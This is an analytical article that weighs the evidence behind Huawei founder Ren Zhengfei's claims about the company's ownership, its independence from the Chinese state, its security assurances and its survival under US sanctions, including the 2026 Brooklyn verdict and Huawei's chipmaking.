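# Criticism and skeptical assessments of Ren Zhengfei's public claims

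## What has Ren Zhengfei claimed, and why do people doubt him?

Ren Zhengfei is the founder and chief executive of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, smartphones and, increasingly, artificial intelligence chips. Born in 1944, he worked as an engineer in the People's Liberation Army, joined the Communist Party in 1978 and left the army a few years later. In 1987 he founded Huawei in Shenzhen as what the South China Morning Post calls a small vendor of telephone switches, and he built it into the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment. The company now has more than 200,000 employees. Its Ascend AI chips are the leading Chinese alternative to those of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market.

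Ren rarely spoke to the press before 2019 but has done so often since, and most of the dispute has been over four of his claims. In January 2019 he told foreign reporters in Shenzhen that Huawei was independent and owned by its employees. A month later he told the American broadcaster CBS that Huawei had never installed a backdoor (a hidden way to bypass equipment's normal security) and would refuse an order to do so. In May 2019, days after the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its trade blacklist, he told Chinese reporters that American politicians underestimated the company and that it had prepared for a cutoff. In June 2025 he told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that Huawei's single chips were a generation behind American ones but that many of them linked together matched the state of the art.

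Ren's recent claims are as bold as his earlier ones. In October 2026 he told the *New York Times* that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips (Stan, 2026, *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*). He also asked the reporters to thank Donald Trump for him, saying that Trump's first-term restrictions had pushed Huawei into self-reliance.

### Chips and sanctions

Huawei designs chips, but for most of its history it left the manufacturing to foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the largest in China is SMIC. Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing technology, called a process node, in nanometers, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number still means more densely packed transistors, and so more computing for the same area and power.

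At the smallest nodes, the leading foundries use EUV lithography, which prints the chip's pattern with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. A foundry without them has to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which costs more and ruins more chips. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. A fast processor with too little HBM is idle much of the time.

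American restrictions have reached all of these, in stages:

- May 2019: The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the blacklist that restricts its access to American goods, software and technology.
- 2020: The department extended the restrictions to certain foreign-made products whose makers use American technology or software, a change that Ganglani (2026), in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*, describes as a tightening of the 2019 controls. TSMC relies on American equipment, and it stopped shipping to Huawei that September.
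- October 2022: The department restricted sales to China as a whole, covering advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It tightened these rules in 2023 and again in 2024, when it added HBM.
- May 2025: The department warned companies anywhere in the world that using Ascend chips could put them in breach of export controls.
- November 2026: The US government moved to restrict remote access to American AI chips through data centers abroad.

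Schneider (2025) wrote in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, an annotated translation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the 2025 warning was likely issued because TSMC had "almost certainly" made the chips under false pretenses. The warning also had consequences inside China. According to reporting by the technology publication The Information, which Schneider cited, one Chinese data center firm halted even the small Ascend order it had planned, and executives at ByteDance and Tencent, which both do a lot of business abroad, worried that adopting the chips would invite American scrutiny.

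### Reasons to exaggerate

Ren's audiences in Washington and at home reward opposite messages. Schneider argued that Huawei and the Chinese government have every incentive to play down what Huawei and SMIC can do. Chinese leaders remember that Made in China 2025, an industrial plan, provoked a backlash abroad by openly aiming to lead in high technology. If American officials believe that Huawei is weak, relaxing the controls on chipmaking inputs looks like a small concession, and hiring people to enforce the existing controls looks like a poor use of money.

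In China, by contrast, Ren has reason to sound confident about Huawei's chips. Huawei has to persuade Chinese firms to build on its Ascend chips instead of waiting for Nvidia's, and it benefits from a government that treats it as a national champion. Dexter Tiff Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that sanctions had made Beijing "double down" on supporting the company. Schneider pointed out that in a single 2025 interview, Ren conceded that his chips lagged and then called worries about chips unnecessary.

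This argument from motive proves little by itself, because an honest executive whose chips were one generation behind would say so too. But Ren's claims, whether modest or confident, should not count for much until someone checks them against evidence he does not control.

Claims by Ren's critics and competitors need the same scrutiny. According to Schneider, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has repeatedly called Huawei an enormously powerful competitor that cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. The Information found little market data to confirm the figure. Huang wants permission to sell AI chips in China, and his case is stronger if the ban sends customers to a capable rival. Even if the figure is correct, it is poor evidence about the quality of Huawei's chips, because barring the market leader's best products will raise a rival's share however good its chips are.

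American officials also have policies to defend. Those who wrote the export controls look successful if Huawei is struggling, but a strong Huawei helps them argue for new controls or for money to enforce the old ones. Their estimates of what Huawei can produce are therefore worth reading alongside what they were requesting at the time.

### The Brooklyn verdict

The best-tested evidence on whether Huawei tells the truth comes from a criminal trial, where witnesses faced cross-examination. On November 24, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, but acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The trial lasted more than two months, and prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses to the defense's 15 (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted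 in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). The jury also convicted three Huawei subsidiaries, but no individual stood trial. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, said the company would appeal. Sentencing is set for September 2027, and the penalties could run to billions of dollars (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*).

The Iran charges matter most in judging Ren's assurances because they concern what Huawei told people who relied on its word. US sanctions forbade American banks to provide financial services to Iran, including clearing dollar payments, so a bank with Huawei as a customer needed to know whether any of the money came from Iranian business. Huawei did such business through a company called Skycom. Prosecutors alleged mainly that Huawei deceived its banks by misdescribing its relationship with Skycom and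 assuring them that it obeyed the law. They alleged that the banks then cleared payments that the sanctions prohibited. The 2019 indictment from the U.S. Department of Justice listed five such payments from 2013 and 2014, which totaled about $314,000, a small sum for a company of Huawei's size.

Some of the evidence came from Ren's daughter, Meng Wanzhou, who is Huawei's chief financial officer. Canadian police arrested her in 2018 at the request of the United States, and she went home in 2021 after signing a statement as part of a deal that ended her case. The judge in Brooklyn later ruled that prosecutors could use her admissions against the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Huawei CFO's admissions can be used against the company, US judge rules*). A former HSBC executive told the jury that he had thought Huawei's Iranian dealings were aboveboard because Meng had assured him they were at a meeting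 in 2013 (Law360, *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz*).

The trade-secret evidence is older and less relevant to the company today. Prosecutors said that Huawei had sold routers containing source code from its American competitor Cisco, and that a Huawei worker had taken part of a T-Mobile testing robot out of a laboratory so that colleagues could photograph and measure it. Heberlig answered that the Cisco episode was more than two decades old, that Huawei had recalled the routers it sold in the United States, and that prosecutors had presented the misdeeds of a few employees as a grand conspiracy. He also said that much of the allegedly stolen material was already public. Saunders (2026), in *Huawei versus the US*, an opinion column from the middle of the trial, also asked why so much of the alleged wrongdoing was so old. That is a fair question about relevance, but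 the jury still convicted, and the Iranian payments continued into 2014.

Both sides then claimed more than the verdict supported. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations, Fraud* (2026), Assistant Attorney General Tysen Duva said that Huawei had built its global empire on "a foundation of fraud, theft, and deception." That closely resembles the racketeering charge the jury had just rejected, which accused Huawei of acting as a criminal enterprise. Huawei said that the racketeering acquittal "confirms that these allegations lack factual basis." But an acquittal confirms only that prosecutors failed to prove a charge beyond reasonable doubt, and the same jury returned ten convictions.

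The verdict did not address whether Huawei spied for China, because the counts concerned racketeering, fraud, theft of intellectual property and sanctions. Lee (2026), in *FutureWei Spins Past*, recorded that Judge Ann Donnelly instructed prospective jurors that China and the Communist Party "are not on trial." Saunders, writing after the prosecution had rested, was still asking where the espionage evidence was. Lying to banks about Iran does not show that a company planted backdoors for its government. The convictions do, however, weaken the argument that customers should accept Huawei's assurances on its word alone.

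### What Ren told the FBI in 2007

In the 2019 indictment, prosecutors alleged that Ren, whom they called "Individual-1" and described as Huawei's founder, "falsely stated" to FBI agents in New York in July 2007 that Huawei complied with all US export laws. According to prosecutors, he also told the agents that Huawei had not dealt directly with any Iranian company, and that he believed it had sold equipment to a third party, possibly in Egypt, which had then sold it to Iran. The South China Morning Post quoted the phrase "falsely stated" at the time.

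Prosecutors listed the interview as an overt act, meaning a step taken to carry out a conspiracy, rather than charging it as a separate crime. The charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. The next act on the list was a Huawei senior vice president's testimony to Congress in September 2012 that the company's business in Iran had broken no laws. When the U.S. Department of Justice expanded the case in 2020, it also alleged repeated misstatements about trade secrets, made to FBI agents and the House intelligence committee.

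In October 2026, a former FBI agent told the jury about questioning Ren, according to Law360's *Huawei Founder Played It Cool In FBI Interview, Jury Hears*. The agent testified that Ren had suggested that Huawei had no direct dealings with Iran and respected intellectual property. The remark about Iran matches the indictment's account of July 2007.

The verdict does not settle whether Ren lied, and he was not a defendant. *Huawei rejects US conviction for trade secret theft and fraud* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports convictions that include conspiracy to defraud, apparently the count that included the interview. But a conviction for that offense requires proof of only one overt act by any member of the conspiracy, and a guilty verdict need not identify which act. The sanctions violations alleged in the 2019 indictment begin in November 2007, four months after the interview, so they do not show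 on their own that Ren's statement about export laws was untrue when he made it. His denial of direct dealings with Iranian companies is easier to test. He described the Egyptian sale only as something he believed, which is much harder to prove false.

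## Is Huawei independent of the Chinese state, and are its security assurances credible?

When Ren calls Huawei independent, he could mean that the state does not own the company, does not control it, does not support it, or cannot compel it to act. Foreign governments worry most about compulsion, yet much of the public argument has been about ownership. Even a company owned entirely by private citizens may be unable to refuse an order from the security services.

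### Who owns Huawei?

In 2019 Huawei was showing visiting journalists a ten-volume register, kept in a glass case, naming the employees who, it said, owned the company. Christopher Balding, then an economist at Fulbright University Vietnam, and Donald Clarke, who studies Chinese law at George Washington University, thought it looked like "a Potemkin shareholder register." *Who Owns Huawei?* (Balding and Clarke 2019) set out the company's legal structure that April.

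A holding company, Huawei Investment & Holding, owns all of Huawei Technologies, which makes and sells Huawei's products. The holding company's two registered shareholders are Ren, with about 1%, and the trade union committee, with about 99%. Employees are not registered shareholders. They hold virtual shares, which are contractual rights to a share of the profits and of the company's growth in value. Employees cannot sell these shares to anyone else, and Huawei normally buys them back when an employee leaves.

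Balding and Clarke were much surer of the first of their two conclusions, that the employees do not own Huawei. If the company broke its contract with holders of virtual shares, it would owe them at most damages, and Balding and Clarke saw no sign that the holders would receive whatever remained if Huawei closed and paid its creditors. They also cited a 2016 case in which an employee sued Huawei Technologies, claiming virtual shares based on a document from the holding company. Huawei Technologies persuaded the court that the document did not show that it owed him anything.

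The second conclusion was that Huawei "may be deemed effectively state-owned" if the union committee's stake is genuine and the committee works as Chinese unions generally do. When a Chinese trade union dissolves, its assets go to the union body above it, and the Communist Party controls the national federation at the top. Balding and Clarke admitted that they did not know who sat on the committee or how it made decisions, but argued that Huawei had this information and should produce it.

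Jiang Xisheng, chief secretary of Huawei's board, replied at a press conference that the committee existed to meet legal requirements. He said it organized badminton and hiking and had no part in business decisions, as Li reported in *Huawei fights back against claim in research paper*. If that is right, the union hierarchy does not run Huawei, but the registered owner of 99% of the company is also an owner in name only.

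Wang Jun, a company-law scholar in Beijing, gave a fuller reply in a paper that appeared in English in *Who Really Owns Huawei?*, an issue of the newsletter Pekingnology. The newsletter's author, who works for the state news agency Xinhua, said he had translated the paper on his own initiative. Wang argued that the committee is a nominee, holding the shares in its own name on behalf of others, and that Chinese courts enforce such arrangements. He reasoned that because employees paid for the shares and receive the dividends, the shares are not union property and would not pass up the union hierarchy.

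Wang also compared Huawei's assets with those reported by the national union federation. The federation reported that enterprises and institutions belonging to unions at county level and above had total assets of about 52 billion yuan in 2017. Huawei alone had 505 billion yuan, so the federation clearly was not counting Huawei as its own.

Huawei's odd ownership structure also has an ordinary explanation. Chinese law allows a limited liability company no more than 50 shareholders, and Huawei had more than 96,000 employees with virtual shares at the end of 2018. Other types of company can have more shareholders, but those with over 200 come under the securities regulator. In *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, the legal scholar Colin Hawes traced the use of a union to rules that Shenzhen issued in 1997. The rules required companies with employee shareholding plans to register the union as nominee,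 and gave the union no decision-making power.

According to Hawes, Clarke conceded in a private exchange in February 2020 that the suggestion of state ownership was hypothetical and assumed that the union exercised independent control. The concession adds little, since the 2019 paper had already stated that condition, and it does not affect the argument that the employees are not owners.

In a reply that appears in Pekingnology's *Prof. Balding has (apparently) responded to this newsletter on Huawei* (2021), Balding called it a contradiction to say that the union committee legally owns 99% of Huawei but that the stake is not its asset. That misses Wang's point, because a nominee legally owns property that it holds for someone else. Balding's comparison with a mutual fund is better, because investors own part of the fund, whereas Huawei's employees own no part of the committee that holds their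 shares. He concluded that legal ownership makes "absolutely no difference" because the Party controls everything in China. If so, his original argument about the union was unnecessary, and a Chinese company with ordinary shareholders would be just as suspect.

The case for state ownership through the committee is therefore weak. Ren's claim that employees own Huawei is true in that they put up money and share in the profits and losses, but it is misleading if listeners think employees hold stock like the shareholders of a listed company.

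### Who controls it?

Employees who hold virtual shares have some governance rights, although Balding and Clarke wrote that employees have none. These shareholders elect a Representatives' Commission of 115 people, with one vote per share, and the commission elects the board. But senior managers have most of the influence, because they tend to hold more shares and the existing board nominates new directors. Hawes also noted that 32 of the commission's seats are "default" positions, which he took to mean that senior managers fill them automatically. Wang, who was defending Huawei, concluded that it was more realistic to say that management controls the company than that the union does.

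Ren has a veto that no other individual at Huawei has. According to Wang's summary of the company's account, he can block nominations of directors and supervisors, capital increases, and changes to the main governance documents, but he cannot make decisions alone. Ren has said that the veto can be inherited but that he does not intend to pass it to his daughter. Founders elsewhere have similar or greater powers. Hawes pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg had more than 57% of the votes at Facebook. Still, Ren can block any change in who runs Huawei with only about 1% of the equity. Calling the company "employee-owned" obscures his influence at least as much as it might obscure the government's.

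Huawei also has a Communist Party branch, which Chinese law requires of a private business if three or more Party members who work there request one. The branch dates from 1995 and had 12,000 members by 2007, about 14% of the workforce. Hawes argued that managers had turned it into a training department for employees' ethics and resilience. His evidence includes interviews that Party officials at Huawei gave to Chinese media, which are good evidence of the branch's everyday work but would be unlikely to reveal a confidential instruction. Hawes himself criticized Huawei for its vague denials, since other private Chinese companies publish details of what their branches do.

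Claims that the Chinese army backs Huawei have a narrow base. In 2000 the journalist Bruce Gilley reported seeing three telephone switches at a Huawei plant addressed to the army's telecommunications bureau. A Huawei executive told him that sales to the military were under 1% of the total. In 2005 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, put the share at 5 to 6%, relying on unnamed industry experts, and called the military Huawei's political patron. Hawes found that Gilley's article was RAND's only written source on Huawei. The House intelligence committee then relied on RAND in its 2012 report. The three accounts are therefore not independent, since they rest largely on Gilley's magazine article. Huawei told the committee that military sales had fallen to 0.1%, but that figure, like the executive's, comes from an interested party.

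### How much has the state helped?

Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wrote in *Time* in November 2026 that Huawei was self-made. He said that, like many leading American companies, it had started small and reinvested its sales revenue in research, according to the Chinese translation in 观察者网's *华为轮值董事长罕见在美国《时代》杂志刊文* (2026). He also said that Huawei's Western competitors in the 1990s all had joint ventures with its customers.

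Hawes described how Huawei set up 27 joint ventures in the 1990s, with investors from more than 170 state telecom branches and local governments. Employees and officials at the telecom companies bought shares in the ventures and received part of the profit when their employers bought Huawei equipment. One venture guaranteed them 15% a year. The state telecom companies could also borrow cheaply from state banks to pay for the equipment. Huawei's revenue rose from about 100 million yuan in 1992 to 4.1 billion in 1997.

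The government later made telecom companies use open tenders, and Huawei bought out its partners. By then it was expanding abroad, where Chinese state banks lent to its customers. Hawes objected that other governments do this too, including the United States, which finances Boeing's exports. He is right that export credit does not show control, but it does count against the account that Huawei grew on sales revenue alone.

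In the best-known estimate, the *Wall Street Journal* calculated in December 2019 that Huawei had had access to as much as $75 billion in state support. About $46 billion of that was loans, credit lines and other help from state lenders, and up to $25 billion was tax savings. Grants came to only $1.6 billion. The $75 billion figure is a poor measure of what the state gave Huawei, because borrowers repay loans and may never use a credit line. Huawei rejected the newspaper's account.

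In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, had warned that Huawei was getting about $30 billion in state funding for a network of chip plants, some of them under other companies' names. That is the figure usually cited, but it is an estimate of secret spending, and the association's members compete with Chinese producers, so it is best read as an indication of scale.

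Huawei said in April 2019 that it had no state funds. This may well be true of its share capital, but it leaves out loans, tax breaks and state money for its suppliers. Days earlier, *The Times* of London had carried a much more serious allegation. An anonymous British source told the newspaper that the CIA had told allied spy chiefs that Huawei took money from the Chinese army and state intelligence. The CIA did not publish evidence for the claim.

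Ren has changed how he publicly describes Huawei's relationship to politics and the country. In January 2019 he told foreign reporters that he saw no "close connection between my personal political beliefs and the businesses of Huawei," according to *Huawei’s reclusive founder praises Donald Trump and denies espionage allegations*. In October 2026 he told the *New York Times* that after the American crackdown Huawei became "a company of our own country," as Stan reported. He had attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025. In May 2026, shortly before Donald Trump visited Beijing, state television showed Ren guiding Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang around a Huawei chip laboratory that had never been shown publicly. The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei’s secret chip lab on national TV* (2026) interpreted the footage as an official endorsement and a message to the American delegation.

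Ren's October remark was about the effects of sanctions, and he may have meant only that Huawei now depends on Chinese suppliers and customers, so it would be a stretch to read it as an admission of state ownership. Still, the government openly defends Huawei. After the Brooklyn verdict, Beijing accused the United States of "suppressing" Chinese firms, according to The New Indian Express' *Beijing slams US for 'suppressing' Chinese firms after Huawei conviction* (2026). It is much harder for Ren to present Huawei as a private business that happens to be Chinese now than it was in 2019.

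### What did Ren promise about security?

Ren gave his best-known assurances in January 2019 at a meeting with the foreign press, his first in three years according to *Huawei Founder Ren Zhengfei Breaks Silence as Global Pressures Mount* (Barrett, 2019). He said that no Chinese law required companies to install backdoors, and that neither he nor Huawei had ever received a government request for improper information. He promised that Huawei would refuse such a request, and later repeated that promise to CBS.

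These statements need different kinds of evidence, though people often quote them as a single promise. "We never have" is a claim about the past, which one confirmed backdoor would refute but no number of clean inspections could fully prove. "We never would" is a statement of intent that nobody can test until an order arrives, and it depends on who is in charge at the time, which may not be Ren, who is 82. "No law can make us" is a claim about Chinese law, which readers can compare with the text of the law.

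Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Neither article mentions backdoors, so Ren was correct if he meant that no statute orders companies to build them. But a general duty to assist could cover building a backdoor, or something simpler, such as handing over information about a customer's network.

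Huawei commissioned a legal opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to American regulators in 2018. The firm's lawyers concluded that Chinese law did not empower the government to make equipment manufacturers plant backdoors. They gave weight to the phrase "in accordance with the law," which in their view held government agencies to limits set elsewhere in the law. Clarke disputed the opinion in 2019, arguing that it dealt with the wording of statutes when the practical question was whether a company could refuse a government demand. In his view, Chinese law does not restrain the government as the opinion assumed.

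Clarke's objection is more persuasive, because an outside customer needs to know what would happen if Huawei said no, and the opinion offered no example of a company that had refused an intelligence agency and won in court. The concern also predates the law. In 2012 the House committee wrote that Huawei "would be obligated to co-operate with any request by the Chinese government," a passage Hawes quoted. By early 2019, European as well as American officials were citing China's laws as evidence that private firms were potential arms of the state, according to ChinaFile's *What Do the Huawei Indictments Mean for the Future of Global Tech?* (2019).

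Hawes has been Huawei's most thorough academic defender, but in his book chapter he declined to say that Huawei could refuse a direct order to help the security services. In a later essay, Hawes (2022) argued that Chinese companies regularly resist Party orders that threaten their commercial interests. Both can be true, since resisting an environmental campaign is much easier than resisting the Ministry of State Security. His examples of resistance and of corruption among security officials do not include a company refusing an espionage request.

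Ren's commercial argument is stronger. About half of Huawei's revenue came from abroad, and the discovery of a backdoor would have destroyed that business. This gave Ren an excellent reason to resist government requests for one, and to tell the government why it should not ask. But the deterrent weakens as countries exclude Huawei anyway, and it works less well against a one-time operation in a crisis, when a government might accept the loss of a company's exports.

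### What have inspectors and intelligence agencies found?

No other Western country has publicly examined Huawei's equipment as closely as Britain has. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in 2010. Huawei pays for it and employs its staff, while a board led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversees the work. In 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, and said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

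Hawes took this to mean that the NCSC had detected no state interference in Huawei equipment used in Britain. But the statement concerned only the defects that the inspectors had identified. The inspectors had also struggled to confirm that the source code they examined was the code running in British networks. Bad engineering is a security problem whoever is responsible for it, because any capable attacker can exploit the flaws. It also makes a deliberate backdoor easier to hide, because a planted flaw can look like another mistake.

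These findings only partly explain the British government's decisions. In February 2019, according to Caixin Global (2019), the NCSC judged that there were ways to limit the risk of using Huawei in 5G networks. Ren responded by offering to move investment from the United States to Britain. But in July 2020 the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment and told operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and the NCSC did not think it could vouch for the replacements.

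American officials made stronger accusations but published less evidence for them. In May 2019 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, told CNBC that it was false to say Huawei did not work with the Chinese government, and that Ren was not telling the truth. He cited Chinese law and the company's ties to the Party but presented no case of spying. That spring the *Los Angeles Times* reported, in a passage Hawes quoted, that US intelligence officials had yet to provide hard evidence and that "privately, these officials admit they don't have any."

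The most specific official allegation came in February 2020, when American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that since at least 2009 Huawei had been able to secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces that carriers maintain for police wiretaps. Huawei denied this, saying that carriers control those interfaces and that its staff could not get in without the carriers' permission. The officials had shared intelligence with allies but gave the public no technical evidence, such as a device or code that independent engineers could examine. They alleged that Huawei had this capability but did not show that it had used it.

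Bloomberg wrote in December 2021 about a suspected operation in which Chinese spies among Huawei's technicians put malicious code into an Australian network in 2012. The code had mostly deleted itself before investigators arrived, and they reconstructed the attack partly from informants and intercepted conversations. Two of Australia's three big carriers denied that it had happened to them, and the third said it had never used Huawei equipment in its network. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's senior leaders knew. If the account is accurate, it would show that Huawei's access to customers' networks can put them at risk however sincere Ren is, but not that he lied.

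Public evidence does not contradict Ren's statement that Huawei has never planted a backdoor, although governments may know more than they have released. Most governments that exclude Huawei argue that the Chinese state could compel it to cooperate in the future, and that a country could not quickly replace its telephone network after finding out. They do not claim to have caught the company planting a backdoor. The European Commission took this approach in January 2026, when it proposed rules that would require mobile operators across the EU to phase out equipment from suppliers it designates as high-risk. The proposal did not name Huawei, but the company objected that the rules would judge suppliers by their country of origin instead of technical evidence.

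## Did Huawei survive sanctions as Ren said it would?

Huawei survived, as Ren said in May 2019 that it would, and its revenue in 2025 was almost as high as in its best year. His more specific forecasts were much less accurate. Some were too confident, but at least as many were too gloomy.

Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, but it publishes annual accounts. The figures below for 2018 to 2021 are from its *2021 Annual Report*, and the rest are from its later results.

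| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 59.3 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 62.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 113.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 87.0 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 62.6 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 68.0 |

Huawei's revenue fell by 28.6% in 2021, but by 2025 it had recovered to 1.2% below its 2020 peak, without adjusting for inflation. Growth had slowed again by then, to 2.2%, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*. Profit is a poorer guide to how the business was doing, because large gains from selling parts of the company gave Huawei a record profit in 2021 even though sales fell.

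### What Ren predicted in 2019

On May 24, 2019, nine days after the Commerce Department announced the blacklisting, Ren told Bloomberg, "We will definitely be able to survive." He compared Huawei to a plane full of holes that its crew had to mend in flight. He said half of Huawei's chips came from American companies and half from Huawei itself, and that the company would use more of its own if Washington tightened the restrictions. He expected Huawei to miss its growth target but keep growing. Chris Lane, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the ban might bring Huawei "to its knees," according to the Bloomberg story, which TechCentral republished.

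The weak point in Ren's plan was that Huawei relied on TSMC to manufacture the advanced versions of what he called "our own chips," which its subsidiary HiSilicon designed. That same month, Ren told Chinese reporters that the more high-end a product was, the more complete were its "spare tyres," Huawei's name for its in-house backups. For phone processors, nearly the opposite was true. The most advanced chips were the hardest to make anywhere else, and Huawei lost its supply when the United States extended its restrictions to foreign foundries in 2020. That August, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said the Kirin processors in its next phones might be the last high-end ones. He also regretted that Huawei had invested in designing chips but not in making them.

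Ren gave his most precise forecast at a panel discussion in Shenzhen on June 17, 2019. He said that sales revenue "will be about 30 billion US dollars lower than forecasted," that it would be about $100 billion a year in 2019 and 2020, and that growth would resume "maybe in 2021" (Huawei, 2019). He more likely meant $30 billion a year, though AP (2019) took the figure as the shortfall over two years. His target for 2019 alone had been $125 billion, so two years at $100 billion would have left revenue about $50 billion short even if he had planned no growth in 2020. When the moderator asked whether employees knew of his plan for 2021, Catherine Chen, a Huawei director, replied that his numbers "may not necessarily be the same every time."

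Ren was much too pessimistic about the first two years. Revenue was about $123 billion in 2019 and $136.7 billion in 2020, according to *Huawei reports small increase in 2020 sales, profits despite U.S. sanctions* (Tomás, 2021). Huawei had stockpiled parts, TSMC kept supplying it until September 2020, and Chinese customers bought more of its phones. In 2021, when Ren had hoped growth would resume, revenue dropped to $99.9 billion, close to what he had predicted for the earlier years.

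Outside analysts also underestimated the fall. In March 2021, Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Fortune (2021) that the damage to Huawei's phone business could cut its revenue by about $30 billion that year. Revenue from phones and other consumer devices fell by about half, and the company's total revenue fell by nearly $37 billion.

Part of that drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand. Huawei sold it in November 2020 to a group of phone dealers and a company backed by the Shenzhen government. By Huawei's count, Honor was shipping more than 70 million phones a year. As a separate company, it could buy American chips again. Sanctions forced the sale, so it is fair to count the lost revenue as damage from them. But Huawei's 2020 revenue included most of a year of Honor's sales and its 2025 revenue included none, so the remaining business recovered somewhat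 more strongly than it appears to in the table.

Huawei also had some help from Washington. From late 2020 the Commerce Department licensed Qualcomm, an American chip designer, to sell it processors for 4G phones. Those chips kept Huawei in the smartphone business, though without 5G, until it had a replacement. The department revoked the license in 2024.

### The warnings of 2022 and 2024

By August 2022, Ren sounded far less sure. In a memo on Huawei's internal forum, he told staff that survival had to be the company's main aim in 2023 and perhaps until 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Is Focused on Surviving Next Three Years, Founder Says*. Huawei would pursue profit and cash flow instead of size, and close businesses that could not earn money. The Pekingnology newsletter's *Ren Zhengfei sends chill down Huawei & economy* translates a fuller text, in which Ren also wrote that the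 world economy was unlikely to improve for three to five years and that he was not sure Huawei would get through 2023 and 2024. The translator marked that text as unconfirmed, and Huawei would neither confirm nor deny the memo to the South China Morning Post.

Ren had reason to worry, since Huawei's revenue had fallen another 5.9% in the first half of 2022 and its profit for the full year was less than a third of the previous year's. But his forecast was wrong about both the company and the world economy. Huawei's revenue rose 10% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, and the world economy grew about 3% in each year.

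The memo was a management tool as well as a prediction. Ren wanted to cut budgets and tie bonuses to profit, and he wrote that everyone should "feel the chill." He has used this method for decades. In a 2001 essay, when Huawei was growing fast, he warned employees that winter was coming. A chief executive who regularly predicts disaster will seem prescient if one arrives and a good manager if none does.

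Ren said in February 2023 that Huawei had replaced more than 13,000 parts with Chinese substitutes and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards in three years, according to *Huawei has replaced thousands of U.S.-banned parts in its products, founder says* (Nellis and Hu, 2023). iTnews Asia's *Huawei has replaced thousands of product parts banned by the US* noted that Reuters could not verify the numbers. Even an exact count would give a connector the same weight as a processor, so the Chinese share of a product's cost is a better measure. Later that year, the Japanese firm Fomalhaut took apart a new Huawei phone for the newspaper *Nikkei* and estimated that Chinese parts made up 47% of the cost of components, up from 29% in a comparable phone from 2020. The estimate supports Ren's claim that Huawei was replacing foreign parts, but it also means that more than half the value was still foreign.

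Ren was gloomy again in October 2024, when he told winners of an international programming contest that Huawei was "still struggling" and could not say it had secured its survival. *Huawei is ‘still struggling,’ says founder Ren Zhengfei* (Lim, 2024) reported that the company had $82.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of that year, though its profit had fallen by almost 14%. If Ren meant that Huawei was in danger of failing, his remark was badly out of date. His complaint about technology was more justified. He said that 99% of Chinese companies could work with the United States, and that they had more computing power and better tools than Huawei.

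### The phone that was not supposed to exist

On August 29, 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on its website without a launch event or prior announcement. The specifications did not name the processor or mention 5G, but buyers who ran speed tests got 5G speeds. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department enforces the export controls, was visiting China that week. Chinese internet users made mock advertisements showing her as the phone's brand ambassador.

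TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to identify their components, examined the Mate 60 Pro for Bloomberg. It found a new main processor, the Kirin 9000S, and concluded from the size and spacing of the chip's features that the Chinese company SMIC had made it with a 7 nm-class process. The phone also contained memory chips from SK Hynix of South Korea. SK Hynix said it had stopped dealing with Huawei when the restrictions came in, and it began an investigation.

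SMIC had no EUV machines and used older immersion lithography machines, which print with 193 nm ultraviolet light through a film of water. In one exposure, these machines can print lines that repeat about every 80 nm, but the finest wires in a 7 nm-class chip repeat about every 40 nm. A foundry can print the finer pattern by splitting it into two or more sets of lines and printing each set in the spaces left by the last. It can also coat both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, leaving two narrower lines in its place. Each pass has to line up with the last to within a few nanometers.

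None of this was secret. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV, and in 2022 TechInsights had found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. But that chip was small and much simpler than a phone processor, and Huawei needed millions of phone processors.

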